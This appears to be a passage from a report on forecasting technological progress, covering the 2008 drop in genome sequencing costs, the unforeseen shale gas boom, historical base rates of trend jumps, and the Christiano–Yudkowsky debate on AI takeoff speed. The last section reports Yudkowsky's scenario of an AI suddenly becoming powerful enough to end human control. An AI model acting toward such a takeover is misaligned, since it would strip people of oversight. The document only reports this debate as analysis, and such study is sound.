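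CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies. A few good years for clean energy in general could make every method look pessimistic. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

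Specialists may do better when asked about what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then converted the ratings into learning rates. For three technologies with known histories, the resulting cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

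### Genome sequencing before 2008

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that a human-sized genome cost $95 million to sequence in September 2001, when the series starts, and $7.1 million in October 2007.

Taking one figure a year, as Farmer and Lafond did, gives six yearly changes up to that point. The cost fell by an average of 35% a year, a drift of −0.43, with a volatility of 0.18. The figures are in current dollars, but inflation makes little difference to a cost falling this fast. In October 2007, a forecaster applying the formula above to those six changes, using the t distribution for a small sample, would have obtained these intervals.

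| October of | Median forecast | 95% interval | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4.6 million | $2.8 million to $7.6 million | $343,000 |
| 2009 | $3.0 million | $1.2 million to $7.4 million | $70,000 |
| 2011 | $1.3 million | $277,000 to $5.8 million | $7,700 |
| 2013 | $536,000 | $67,000 to $4.3 million | $5,100 |

After one year the actual cost was about an eighth of the bottom of the interval. Under the model's assumptions, a cost that low had a probability of about one in 50,000. By 2011 the cost was a 36th of the bottom of the interval, even though the interval had widened considerably.

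Early sequencing costs fluctuated unusually little for a technology improving so quickly. Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to drift across technologies gives a volatility of about 0.35 for a drift of −0.43, twice what the sequencing data showed. Using that higher volatility would have been prudent, but the forecast would still have failed, since the 2008 cost would have been about seven standard deviations from the median.

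Sequencing costs showed no sign of the coming break either. Between January and July 2007 they fell by only about 5%, which looked more like a slowdown.

### What changed in January 2008

The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing. This method makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different points, then sorts the copies by length in a thin tube called a capillary to work out the order of the bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each capillary reads one fragment at a time. The figures from January 2008 are for second-generation machines, which fix enormous numbers of fragments to a surface and read them all at once. The type that came to dominate builds a matching strand on every fragment, one fluorescent base at a time, and photographs the whole surface after each step, so all the fragments share one round of chemicals and one set of images.

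Much of this came from other fields, including fluorescence microscopy, digital cameras and the computing power needed to fit the pieces together, which had been getting cheaper along its own curve. Within genomics, the Human Genome Project had produced a reference sequence in 2001, so laboratories could place the short new fragments by comparing them with it. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, credit the new machines with most of the fall in cost, and also mention economies of scale, better sample preparation and more efficient use of chemicals.

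They report that these instruments arrived in about 2006 and 2007, before NHGRI's cost series switched to them. Someone following the laboratories could have known a different kind of machine was coming, and perhaps roughly what it could do.

According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the older cost figures are based on reading each base six times on average, in fragments of 500 to 600 bases. Most of the newer machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, so their figures are based on 30 readings. The cost of raw sequence therefore fell much further than the cost of a genome. A million bases cost about $400 in October 2007 and about $4 a year later.

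On the other hand, the later genomes are re-sequenced, meaning a laboratory compares them with the reference instead of assembling them from scratch, which would take more readings. The series also leaves out aligning and assembling the fragments, which is harder when they are short. So the headline figure understates the improvement in the machines and probably overstates the saving to a laboratory that wanted a finished genome.

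### How big the break was

DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes 2008 as a decade of cost reduction in a single year. Measured against the earlier trend, it was about seven years of progress, a jump of six years. That is below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a moderate jump, because the cost had already been falling so quickly. Still, the 2008 figure was more than 13 standard errors from the forecast.

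The break was spread over about four years. The cost fell by 57% between October 2007 and January 2008, then by about 80% a year until late 2011, which put it roughly 12 years ahead of the old trend. From then until May 2022 it fell by about 22% a year, slower than the 35% a year of the Sanger era. A genome cost between $500 and $600 by the end of that period. A forecaster who extrapolated the rapid fall in 2011 would have greatly overestimated later declines.

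### The interval widens afterwards

If the forecaster had repeated the calculation in October 2008, with one year of the new technology in the data, the estimated volatility would have risen from 0.18 to 1.00. The 95% interval for the following year would have extended a factor of 13 in either direction, compared with 1.6 a year earlier. It would have run from about $11,000 to $2 million, and the actual cost of $70,000 was well inside. The interval would have been wide enough only because the data already included the jump. To cover the jump in advance, the forecaster would have needed a separate allowance for jumps.

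Farmer and Lafond's table gives sequencing from 2001 to 2013 a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, the highest volatility of any technology listed. Sequencing hardly affected their pooled test, however, because its 13 yearly figures produced only 28 of the 6,391 hindcasts, and only 12 of those started before the break and ended after it.

The jump also distorted the drift. Half of the 12 yearly changes came from the jump and its aftermath, so the average rate described neither the old technology nor the new one. Extending the 2013 figures to late 2021 gives a median forecast of about $7 per genome. The actual cost was between $550 and $850, depending on which of two published versions of NHGRI's table one uses, so the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 75. The 95% interval included the actual cost, but it ran from about a tenth of a cent to $50,000.

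## Shale gas, the boom that forecasters missed

The US shale gas boom, like the jump in genome sequencing, came partly from techniques from other fields. Shale is a dense rock that can hold large amounts of natural gas, but the gas hardly flows until someone cracks the rock. Geologists had known about shale gas since the 1820s, yet in 2000 it made up only 1.6% of US natural gas output. The share rose to 4.1% in 2005 and 23.1% in 2010, as Wang and Krupnick report in *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (2013). By 2012 it was 40.4%, according to Wang and Xue.

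### The size of the miss

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects the country's energy supply decades ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The 2004 edition projected about 1.0 trillion cubic feet of shale gas for 2015, roughly a fifteenth of what the country produced that year. The 2008 edition projected 2.2 trillion for 2030, but by 2010 the country was already producing about 4.9 trillion. The 2013 edition raised the projection for 2030 to 14.2 trillion, and the 2018 edition raised it to 26.9 trillion, twelve times the 2008 figure.

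Projections of total US gas output were also too low. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) lists what each edition of the *Outlook* projected for 2021, when actual output was 34.1 trillion cubic feet.

| Edition | Projected US gas output in 2021 (trillion cubic feet) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 25.5 | 25% |
| 2005 | 21.8 | 36% |
| 2007 | 20.9 | 39% |
| 2009 | 19.8 | 42% |
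| 2011 | 23.5 | 31% |
| 2013 | 26.9 | 21% |
| 2015 | 29.2 | 15% |
| 2017 | 31.0 | 9% |

The projections got worse as the boom approached. Total gas output had fallen from 19.6 trillion cubic feet in 2001 to 18.1 trillion in 2005, which probably made continued decline look likely. The 2009 edition had the largest error, although shale output grew by more than 50% a year on average between 2007 and 2012. The errors carried over into the trade and price projections. In 2005 EIA expected the United States to import a net 8.1 trillion cubic feet in 2021, but the country exported a net 3.9 trillion. The 2009 edition's projected gas price for 2020 was 3.7 times the actual price.

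Other forecasters did no better. The International Energy Agency's 2008 outlook projected that US gas output would shrink slightly between 2006 and 2030. Before the boom, Daniel Yergin of the consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates testified that US gas capacity appeared to be "in permanent decline", as WellWiki's *How the shale gas "revolution" stacks up* records.

EIA describes its projections as what could happen under stated assumptions, such as unchanged laws. It also publishes alternative cases, including one with more oil and gas in the ground and faster technical progress. Output in some years exceeded even that case, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). EIA attributes this mostly to technology. From about 2008, longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates cut costs faster than the model assumed. Demand also grew faster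 than expected as coal plants closed and gas exports increased.

### Where the techniques came from

The boom depended on several techniques, most of which engineers had first developed for something other than shale gas.

Hydraulic fracturing means pumping fluid down a well at high pressure to crack the rock. Sand in the fluid holds the cracks open so that gas can escape. *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From* (Trembath, Jenkins and colleagues, 2012) dates its first use for natural gas to 1947, in limestone. By the 1970s companies were using much larger volumes of fluid and sand to release gas from dense sandstone. In 1978 the Texas company Mitchell Energy, with money from the US Department of Energy, carried out what was then the largest such operation in that kind of rock.

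Horizontal drilling came from the oil industry. A well that turns and runs sideways through a thin layer of rock touches far more of it than a vertical well. The method became practical in the early 1980s, once drillers had motors that could drive the bit from the bottom of the hole and instruments that sent measurements to the surface during drilling. The French company Elf Aquitaine drilled four horizontal wells between 1980 and 1983, and British Petroleum then used the method in Alaska. Wang and Krupnick report that more than 99% of the horizontal wells drilled in the United States in 1990 were in oil formations.

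Oil companies also did most of the work on three-dimensional seismic imaging, which maps underground rock from the echoes of sound waves. Processing the echoes took so much computation that the method spread only after parallel computers arrived in 1985.

Microseismic mapping uses sensors in a neighbouring well to detect the small tremors that fracturing causes, so engineers can see how far the cracks have spread. Wang and Krupnick trace the first systematic research to a geothermal energy project at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the 1970s, while Trembath and colleagues trace it to Sandia National Laboratories' work on coal mines. MPR News' *Decades of federal dollars helped fuel gas boom* (2012) adds that the industry pictured shale deposits with technology reused from tracking Russian submarines. In all three accounts, the technique came from outside the gas industry.

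Slickwater fracturing, which uses a large amount of water, little or no thickening gel and a small amount of sand, made shale profitable. It partly revived an older practice. Water-based fracturing was common in the 1950s, but engineers switched to thick gels after an Exxon subsidiary introduced one in the late 1960s, because gel can carry more sand into the cracks. In the 1990s the energy company UPR went back to water for a sandstone formation in East Texas and got at least as much gas for much less money.

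### Mitchell Energy and the Barnett Shale

Mitchell Energy brought most of these techniques together in the Barnett Shale, a formation in north Texas where it drilled its first well in 1981. The company needed a new source of gas for its processing plant and for a long-term supply contract, which paid about $1.25 per thousand cubic feet above the market price. Early experiments were cheap because the company could deepen wells it was already drilling to shallower rock. Even so, it invested about $250 million in the Barnett between 1981 and 1997 and earned less than that in revenue.

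The engineers fractured the first wells with foam, copying the standard method in the shales of the eastern United States, but soon gave it up. They then used gel on the scale they had learned in the dense sandstone, and spent years making it cheaper. From 1994 they cut the cost of fracturing a well by about 10%, partly by leaving out nitrogen and acid and using lower-grade sand.

In 1996 the engineers fractured a well with far too little gel to carry the usual amount of sand, and it performed very well. The next year they started testing UPR's slickwater method, which went against the consensus that a well needed as much sand as a company could afford. The method cut the cost of fracturing by about half, and the wells produced about as much gas at first and more later. Water can reach smaller cracks than gel can, so it opens up more of the rock.

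Fracturing a Barnett well had cost $350,000 to $450,000 out of a total of $750,000 to $950,000, so halving that cost made the whole well nearly a quarter cheaper. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, the company had reduced drilling costs by 15%, a little over 1% a year. If the cost of a whole well had been falling at that pace, slickwater delivered about 20 years of progress within two or three years, enough for a moderate jump by AI Impacts' measure. Trembath and colleagues give lower fracturing costs, $250,000 to $300,000 before slickwater and about $100,000 after it, but a similar saving.

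A new evaluation in 1999 showed that a 1991 study had underestimated the gas in the Barnett by a factor of at least 2.5. The company then began to fracture an upper layer that it had ignored, re-fracture old wells and drill new ones between them.

Horizontal drilling contributed later than popular accounts of the boom suggest. Mitchell Energy drilled more than 800 vertical wells in the Barnett and attempted only four horizontal wells. Two horizontal wells in 1998 worked mechanically but did not earn enough, and engineers abandoned another in 2000 after spending more than half a million dollars. Horizontal drilling expanded rapidly only after Devon Energy bought the company in January 2002.

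Trembath and colleagues argue that without microseismic mapping, shale drillers were blind and both public and private research would probably have failed. The dates do not fit this claim well. According to Wang and Krupnick, Mitchell Energy tried the technique unsuccessfully in 1995 and 1997 and first succeeded in about 1999 or 2000, after slickwater had already made the wells profitable. The mapping probably mattered more for the later expansion, when companies used it to improve how they fractured wells.

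Historians also disagree about how much credit the government deserves. The Department of Energy spent $137 million on eastern shales between 1978 and 1992, and MPR News puts the tax credit for hard-to-extract gas at $10 billion between 1980 and 2002. The National Research Council credited the department's programme with half of the extra shale gas from the Appalachian region but only 10% of the extra gas from the basin that includes the Barnett. The tax credit closed to new wells at the end of 1992, and Mitchell Energy more than doubled its yearly drilling around that time. So federal support mattered a lot for earlier shale gas and some of the tools, but less for the breakthrough. Golden and Wiseman (2014) attribute the boom to many developments, including infrastructure, public research, property rights and tax relief, as well as George Mitchell's persistence.

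### What a fitted curve would have forecast

EIA made its forecasts with the National Energy Modeling System, which calculates the supply, demand and price of each fuel together from assumptions about resources, technology, economic growth and oil prices. EIA did not extend past trends, so its failure to foresee the boom doesn't show whether a performance curve would have failed too. A fair test of such a curve would take the figures up to 2005 and extend them.

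Power stations paid $2.54 per million British thermal units of gas (roughly a thousand cubic feet) in 1993 and $8.24 in 2005. The price rose by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.24, so there was no improvement to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond had dropped crude oil and petrol from their hindcasts for the same reason. Applying their formula to gas anyway gives a median price of $22 for 2015, with a 95% interval from about $1 to $450. The actual price of $3.27 lies inside the interval, but the range is too wide to be useful for planning.

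Total gas output was 18.1 trillion cubic feet in both 1993 and 2005, so its drift was zero. Its volatility was only about 0.023, which makes the intervals narrow. The 95% interval for 2015 runs from 13.6 trillion to 24.1 trillion, but output that year was 27.1 trillion. For 2021, the top of the interval is 27.3 trillion, and output was 34.1 trillion. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of output that high was about one in 300.

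A forecaster interested specifically in shale could have extrapolated the trend in shale gas output. Output grew by about 9% a year between 1978 and 1998, from about 0.07 trillion to 0.38 trillion cubic feet, and by about 19% a year in the five years to 2005.

| Record extended | Yearly change | Forecast for 2015 | Actual in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas price, 1993 to 2005 | +10% | $22 | $3.27 |
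| Total gas output, 1993 to 2005 | 0% | 18.1 trillion cubic feet | 27.1 trillion |
| Shale gas output, 1978 to 1998 | +9% | 1.6 trillion cubic feet | More than 15 trillion |
| Shale gas output, 2000 to 2005 | +19% | 4.3 trillion cubic feet | More than 15 trillion |

All four forecasts missed badly, but the shale forecasts were better than EIA's. At its 2000 to 2005 growth rate, shale output would have passed 2.2 trillion cubic feet in about 2011, a level that EIA in 2008 did not expect until 2030. But it would also have reached 61 trillion in 2030, nearly twice all the gas that the United States produced in 2021. Simple extrapolation of shale output therefore gave a useful warning for about a decade, but absurd results after that.

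Prices and total output gave no warning of the boom because they measure what the market already supplies. Engineers could make steady progress on shale gas with almost no effect on either figure until it cost less to produce than it sold for.

### Wells and the break-even price

A forecaster who tracked individual wells and compared their cost with the price of gas might have seen the boom coming. Mitchell Energy cut the time to drill a Barnett well from about 20 days in the early 1980s to 11 in the mid-1990s. Only one of its first 20 Barnett wells counted as commercial in 1987, but returns improved over the next decade. By 1997 the company had drilled 304 wells in the two areas with the best geology, and on average they made money, though less than its target. Another 25 wells in harder areas were unprofitable. Shale gas was thus close to breaking even before slickwater arrived, and was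 already profitable in the best areas.

Near such a threshold, small errors in a cost forecast become large errors in a forecast of output. Suppose the break-even gas price for the many drilling sites in a field averages $6, with a standard deviation of $1. At a market price of $4, about 2% of the sites are worth drilling. If costs fall by a tenth, the share rises to 6%, and if they fall by a sixth, to nearly 12%. A forecaster who expected costs to fall by a tenth when they actually fell by a sixth would overestimate the cost of a well by 8% but underestimate the number of sites worth drilling by about half.

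Changes in the gas price have the same effect. In this example, a rise from $4 to $6 would make half the sites worth drilling, and the actual price more than tripled between 1999 and 2005. Companies also learn from each new well how to make the next one cheaper or more productive. An early error in forecasting the number of wells therefore grows, and output can rise exponentially when the forecast was linear.

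If the threshold caused the boom, forecasters had the right variables and should have reported a very wide range of outcomes. If the boom instead came from a cause that no model included, better data on wells would not have helped, and forecasters could only have allowed for surprises in general.

Each account explains different years. In 1995, nobody could have predicted from records of Barnett wells that a method from a sandstone formation would halve the cost of fracturing them. Without that method, steady improvement might not have been enough. The pipeline company that had been paying above the market price bought out its contract that year, which put the whole programme in doubt. If drilling had stopped, the learning would have stopped too. By 2008, however, companies had been using slickwater in the Barnett for about ten years and horizontal drilling for about six. The threshold and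 the feedback from drilling therefore explain EIA's projection of 2.2 trillion cubic feet for 2030 better than an unforeseeable invention does.

The forecaster would also have needed data that few people had. Until 2002, George Mitchell's company did almost all the work in the Barnett. By 1995 it had completed 264 wells there, while its competitors had completed only 20. Mitchell put off a research partnership with the Gas Research Institute, an industry body, because publicity might have made it harder to lease land cheaply. The National Petroleum Council left the Barnett out of its 1992 assessment of US gas because too little was known about it. EIA knew that very dense rock might contain huge volumes of gas, but noted in 1993 that nobody knew the volume or the cost precisely. An experience curve for wells, combined with a break-even price, could have shown that a boom was possible, but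 could hardly have shown when it would come or how large it would be.

### Learning once the method worked

Once companies had settled on horizontal, fractured wells and were drilling thousands of them, costs and output began to follow experience again. Fukui, Greenfield and colleagues (2017) fitted an experience curve to shale gas in *Experience curve for natural gas production by hydraulic fracturing*. In *Big Frack Attack*, Pirrong (2023) estimated how much of the boom came from learning by doing.

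Pirrong used records of horizontal wells drilled up to December 2017 in five gas basins and five oil basins. For each well, he counted how many wells the same company had already drilled in the basin and how many its competitors had drilled. He related the well's output to both counts, allowing for the well's length, the number of wells nearby, the price of oil or gas and a time trend. In the Barnett, a company that had doubled its own experience got about 9% more gas from a new well in the well's first year.

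The experience of other companies had a less consistent effect. In four of the five gas basins, more drilling by competitors was associated with lower output from new wells. Pirrong suggests that this is partly because companies drill the most promising sites first, so later wells tend to be in worse rock even as the industry improves. Unlike an experience curve for a factory, one for a mine or an oilfield combines the effects of learning and declining site quality.

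He had no cost figures for individual wells, so he inferred changes in cost from how many wells companies drilled at a given price. Adding this effect to the gains in output per well, he estimates that learning accounted for 19% of the growth in gas output in the median basin and 38% of the growth in oil output. The share for gas ranged from 12% to 75% across basins.

The estimates for drilling numbers are less secure than those for output per well. In the Barnett, a doubling of the industry's experience is associated with about 3.3 times as many new wells at the same price. This effect is so large that it probably includes other things that grew during the boom, such as pipelines, leases and investors' confidence, which would make the Barnett's total of 61% too high. But Pirrong thinks his figures may understate learning because the rock was getting worse. Drilling speed improved over time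 but not with experience, which he attributes to technical progress from outside. By his median estimates, more than half of the growth in oil output and about four-fifths of the growth in gas output came from causes other than learning.

Fitzgerald also found that producers in the Williston Basin of North Dakota and Montana got more from their fractured wells as they gained experience. The gains were larger for the companies that operated the wells than for the contractors who fractured them. This is some evidence against Pirrong's suggestion that learning spreads between companies mainly through service contractors.

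Pirrong also used his estimates to study the fall in oil prices from 2014 to 2016, when Saudi Arabia increased its output. He calculates that US shale oil output would have been about 750,000 barrels a day higher if prices had been 20% higher. But the experience companies missed by drilling less reduced their later supply by only about 22,500 barrels a day at a price of $70. As Wright's law implies, the effect was small because they had already drilled so many wells.

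### Lessons about method transfer

Method transfer is the use in one field of a technique developed in another. The technique usually improves for years in its original field, and only that field's record shows the improvement. When engineers make it work elsewhere, the second field gains years of progress at once. A curve fitted to the second field's past does not reflect this progress, however long and smooth the record is.

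A new method can make a trend jump, change its slope, or both. Genome sequencing costs fell abruptly when laboratories changed machines. US gas output changed slope instead, with no growth between 1993 and 2005 and then growth of about 4% a year until 2021. The rise was gradual because companies had to apply the new methods one well at a time.

Forecasters can look in neighbouring fields for techniques that might transfer. By the late 1980s horizontal drilling was commercial for oil, and fracturing with water was already decades old, so someone could have listed both as possibilities for shale, though without a date for either. Horizontal drilling took more than ten years to spread from oil wells to the Barnett, and water fracturing took about forty.

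Such a list would also not have shown which technique would work. Mitchell Energy's experience with foam did not carry over from the eastern shales, and neither did its first assumptions about how the wells would produce. Microseismic mapping failed twice before it succeeded, and the company tried horizontal drilling four times without adopting it. Slickwater worked quickly, but only where a layer of limestone beneath the shale kept the cracks from spreading into water-bearing rock. Histories of a boom focus on the techniques that transferred successfully, which makes transfer look more reliable than it is.

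Shale gas also had unusual advantages. Its price rose steeply while its costs were falling. American landowners often own the minerals under their land, so Mitchell Energy could lease large areas cheaply and recover its research spending by selling itself for $3.5 billion. Trembath and colleagues point out that countries such as Russia, China and Poland had shale and active gas industries but no comparable boom, and take this as evidence that American public research was important. The same comparison fits Wang and Krupnick's emphasis on private mineral rights, pipelines and a competitive industry just as well.

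The comparison with AI is looser. Gas output depends on price, geology and the number of drilling rigs, which have no close counterparts in a model's test scores. An AI developer can also build a new method into its next model and release it to all users at once, so a transfer of the kind behind AlphaFold 2 or the reasoning models could appear in the record much more suddenly than slickwater did in national gas output.

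## How often historical trends have jumped

Genome sequencing and shale gas are well known partly because their trends broke, so they are little help in judging how often trends break in general. Estimating this base rate requires a set of comparable past cases that includes trends that stayed smooth as well as those that jumped. AI Impacts tried to do this between 2015 and 2020, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere later made a separate estimate by a different method. Both wanted to know how likely a jump in AI was.

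### The AI Impacts survey

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. People sent in suggestions in response to questions on Facebook and Quora and a cash bounty, and the researchers found others by searching online for images of abrupt graphs. For each case, they looked for a measure that the technology should have affected and for historical data on it. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data. The results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to particle accelerators.

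AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents, so its size depends on how that rate is estimated. The researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was clearly something else, and favored exponential when in doubt. They calculated the rate as the average between the last point before the suspected jump and an earlier point they chose. They kept the old rate after one jump but switched to the faster one after two in a row. They also subtracted the years that had actually passed, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump.

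Some records were so sparse or erratic that almost any new point would fall far from the trend line. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called those that did "robust".

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events because one event can affect several trends. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century. Five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years, and the other 48 were less clear. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the ten are:

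- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of 1918
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress. The average trend had such jumps at a rate of about 0.1% a year. (Pooling every year of every trend gives about 0.02%, but thousands of years of poor early data dominate that figure.) Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts give very little evidence about jumps this rare.

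Jumps often came with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new family of materials raised it by 26 years' worth of progress in 1986 and by another 140 years' worth in 1987, after which it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not simply assume that progress will return to its old rate.

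### The 1919 flight and the *Great Eastern*

Until 1919, ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic, and liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that ships had been gaining about a fifth of a knot a year.

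The airspeed record rose steadily, with no jump in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed. But no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then planes were much faster. The transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of progress in aviation all at once.

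The intercontinental missile of 1957 was a similar case, but more predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any missile that crossed would break the speed record by a huge margin. AI Impacts estimates the jump at about 500 years of progress and argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted it. A curve fitted only to transatlantic speeds would not have predicted it.

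The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest Royal Navy ships because no long record exists for all ships. It measured 22,990 tons by the method of the time, about six times as much as the largest earlier warship, the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, at 3,759 tons. AI Impacts calculates a jump equal to 416 years of earlier growth, which implies a rate of about 0.43% a year, close to the average since 1701. But the naval record grew by about 0.8% a year between 1804 and 1852, and at that rate the jump would have been about 210 years.

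The percentage growth rate was itself rising, and a hyperbola fits the record better than an exponential. If T is the tonnage, 1/T³ falls in a nearly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. The formula implies ships of unlimited size by that year, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend, whatever its size.

This nearly eliminates the jump, but only because the curve forecasts infinitely large ships in 1869. The *Great Eastern* held the record for length until 1899, so Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress*, puts the jump at 41 years. That figure measures how long the rest of the industry took to catch up, which nobody could have known in 1858.

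Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship was also a commercial failure. Size was a feature of the ship rather than its purpose, and Brunel could build far beyond the trend because he was willing to ignore what customers would pay for. The survey's 16 trends in product features, such as size or height, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that measured something close to a product's main purpose had two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate.

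### Chess and image recognition

The survey includes two records from AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a point in about 2007 that was four or five years ahead of the trend.

The other record comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images. Every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, while no rival got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend if the error rate was falling linearly, four if the logarithm of the error was falling linearly, and six if the reciprocal was rising linearly. The trend was only two years old, too short to tell which of these was right.

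AlexNet falls short of the survey's lowest threshold, although it is widely seen as a turning point in AI. As with the 2008 drop in sequencing costs, it falls short partly because progress was already fast.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere warned against basing a base rate on the *Great Eastern*, which he had noticed because it was surprising, and suggested working through a general list of fields instead. He later did this with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, including candle making, condoms, radar and the roller coaster. He judged whether each technology had ever advanced suddenly, relying mostly on its Wikipedia article.

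He thought 19 of the 50 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the advances, or 24%, as big. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. Even if every judgement were correct, the sample is small, and 12 in 50 is compatible with a true share of about 14% to 37%.

Sempere estimated the yearly chance of a jump from 11 technologies that had a big advance, leaving out printing, whose jump came long before the others. For each, he counted the years to the jump from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, so he took the chance of a jump to be roughly 1% a year for technologies that ever have one. Multiplying this by the share of technologies that do, about 10%, gives 0.1% a year for a technology in general.

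A weakness of the 1% figure is that the average leaves out every technology that has not jumped yet, some of which may still jump after a very long wait. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to perhaps a 30% chance that a large, robust jump would ever happen and, if it would, a 2% chance each year. He said he had not derived these numbers in a principled way.

### Why the two counts do not combine

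Both methods give about 0.1% a year, but each has a flaw that makes their agreement less convincing. AI Impacts counted jumps in carefully measured trends, but its sample was biased because people had suggested most of those trends for looking sudden. Sempere counted whole fields from a list compiled without jumps in mind, but he had no data on most of them and relied on his own judgement.

Researchers will also find more technologies with a jump if they check several measures of each technology than if they choose one measure beforehand. For cotton gins, AI Impacts lists eight possible measures, including output per worker, cost and injuries. If a technology has a 10% chance of a jump on each measure, its chance of at least one jump across five independent measures is 41%.

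A technology can also jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar. Sempere counted the transistor among his 12 big advances because of a type invented in 1959 that made integrated circuits possible. Critics replied that this type was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and that computing per dollar kept improving at almost the same pace.

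AI Impacts calls its 32% a loose upper bound because it went looking for jumps, though it may also have missed some jumps in trends that covered only short periods. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He had thought a big jump plausible in seven of them, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. Three of seven is a little more than the third he had guessed, but seven cases are far too few to calibrate one method against the other.

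### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

Whether any such rate applies to AI is part of an older dispute over how suddenly AI will advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took Hanson's side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that advanced AI would transform the economy over several years, with world output doubling within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its usual trend until an AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to end human control. MIRI (2021) published a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

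Christiano argues that building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so weaker systems will come first. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it proves little. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano replies that his claim is about what systems can do, not about their parts. If some AI could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier one could have done the same in a month and would already have changed the world.

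Yudkowsky and Christiano then disagree about whether a slightly weaker AI would have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron causes 0.999 new ones on average and grows without limit if each causes 1.001. Christiano answers that people already improve AI, so AI would have to overtake the rate of human progress. He expects AI first to double the speed of research, then perhaps to double it again in six months and again in three. On this view, AI takes over the work when it is about as fast as people, not when it is thousands of times faster.

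Yudkowsky's main historical case is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft, so he argues that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, and measures that people try hard to improve tend to rise steadily. Yudkowsky answers that this explains why the gain was an accident, but doesn't rule out engineers coming across a similar one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds another possibility, that the human advantage came largely from language and from sharing discoveries within groups.

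Christiano's strongest argument is probably about money. He says that small teams can make large gains in a neglected field, but not in one where rivals are spending heavily and have already found the easy improvements. He attributes the jump in computer Go with AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program, to a move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argues that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of that jump. Yudkowsky doubts that spending will be spread evenly across every promising idea. He points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which surprised specialists even though the field had already seen its predecessor. He also argues that regulation would keep many useful early systems from earning much, so a crucial idea could remain poorly funded and little known.

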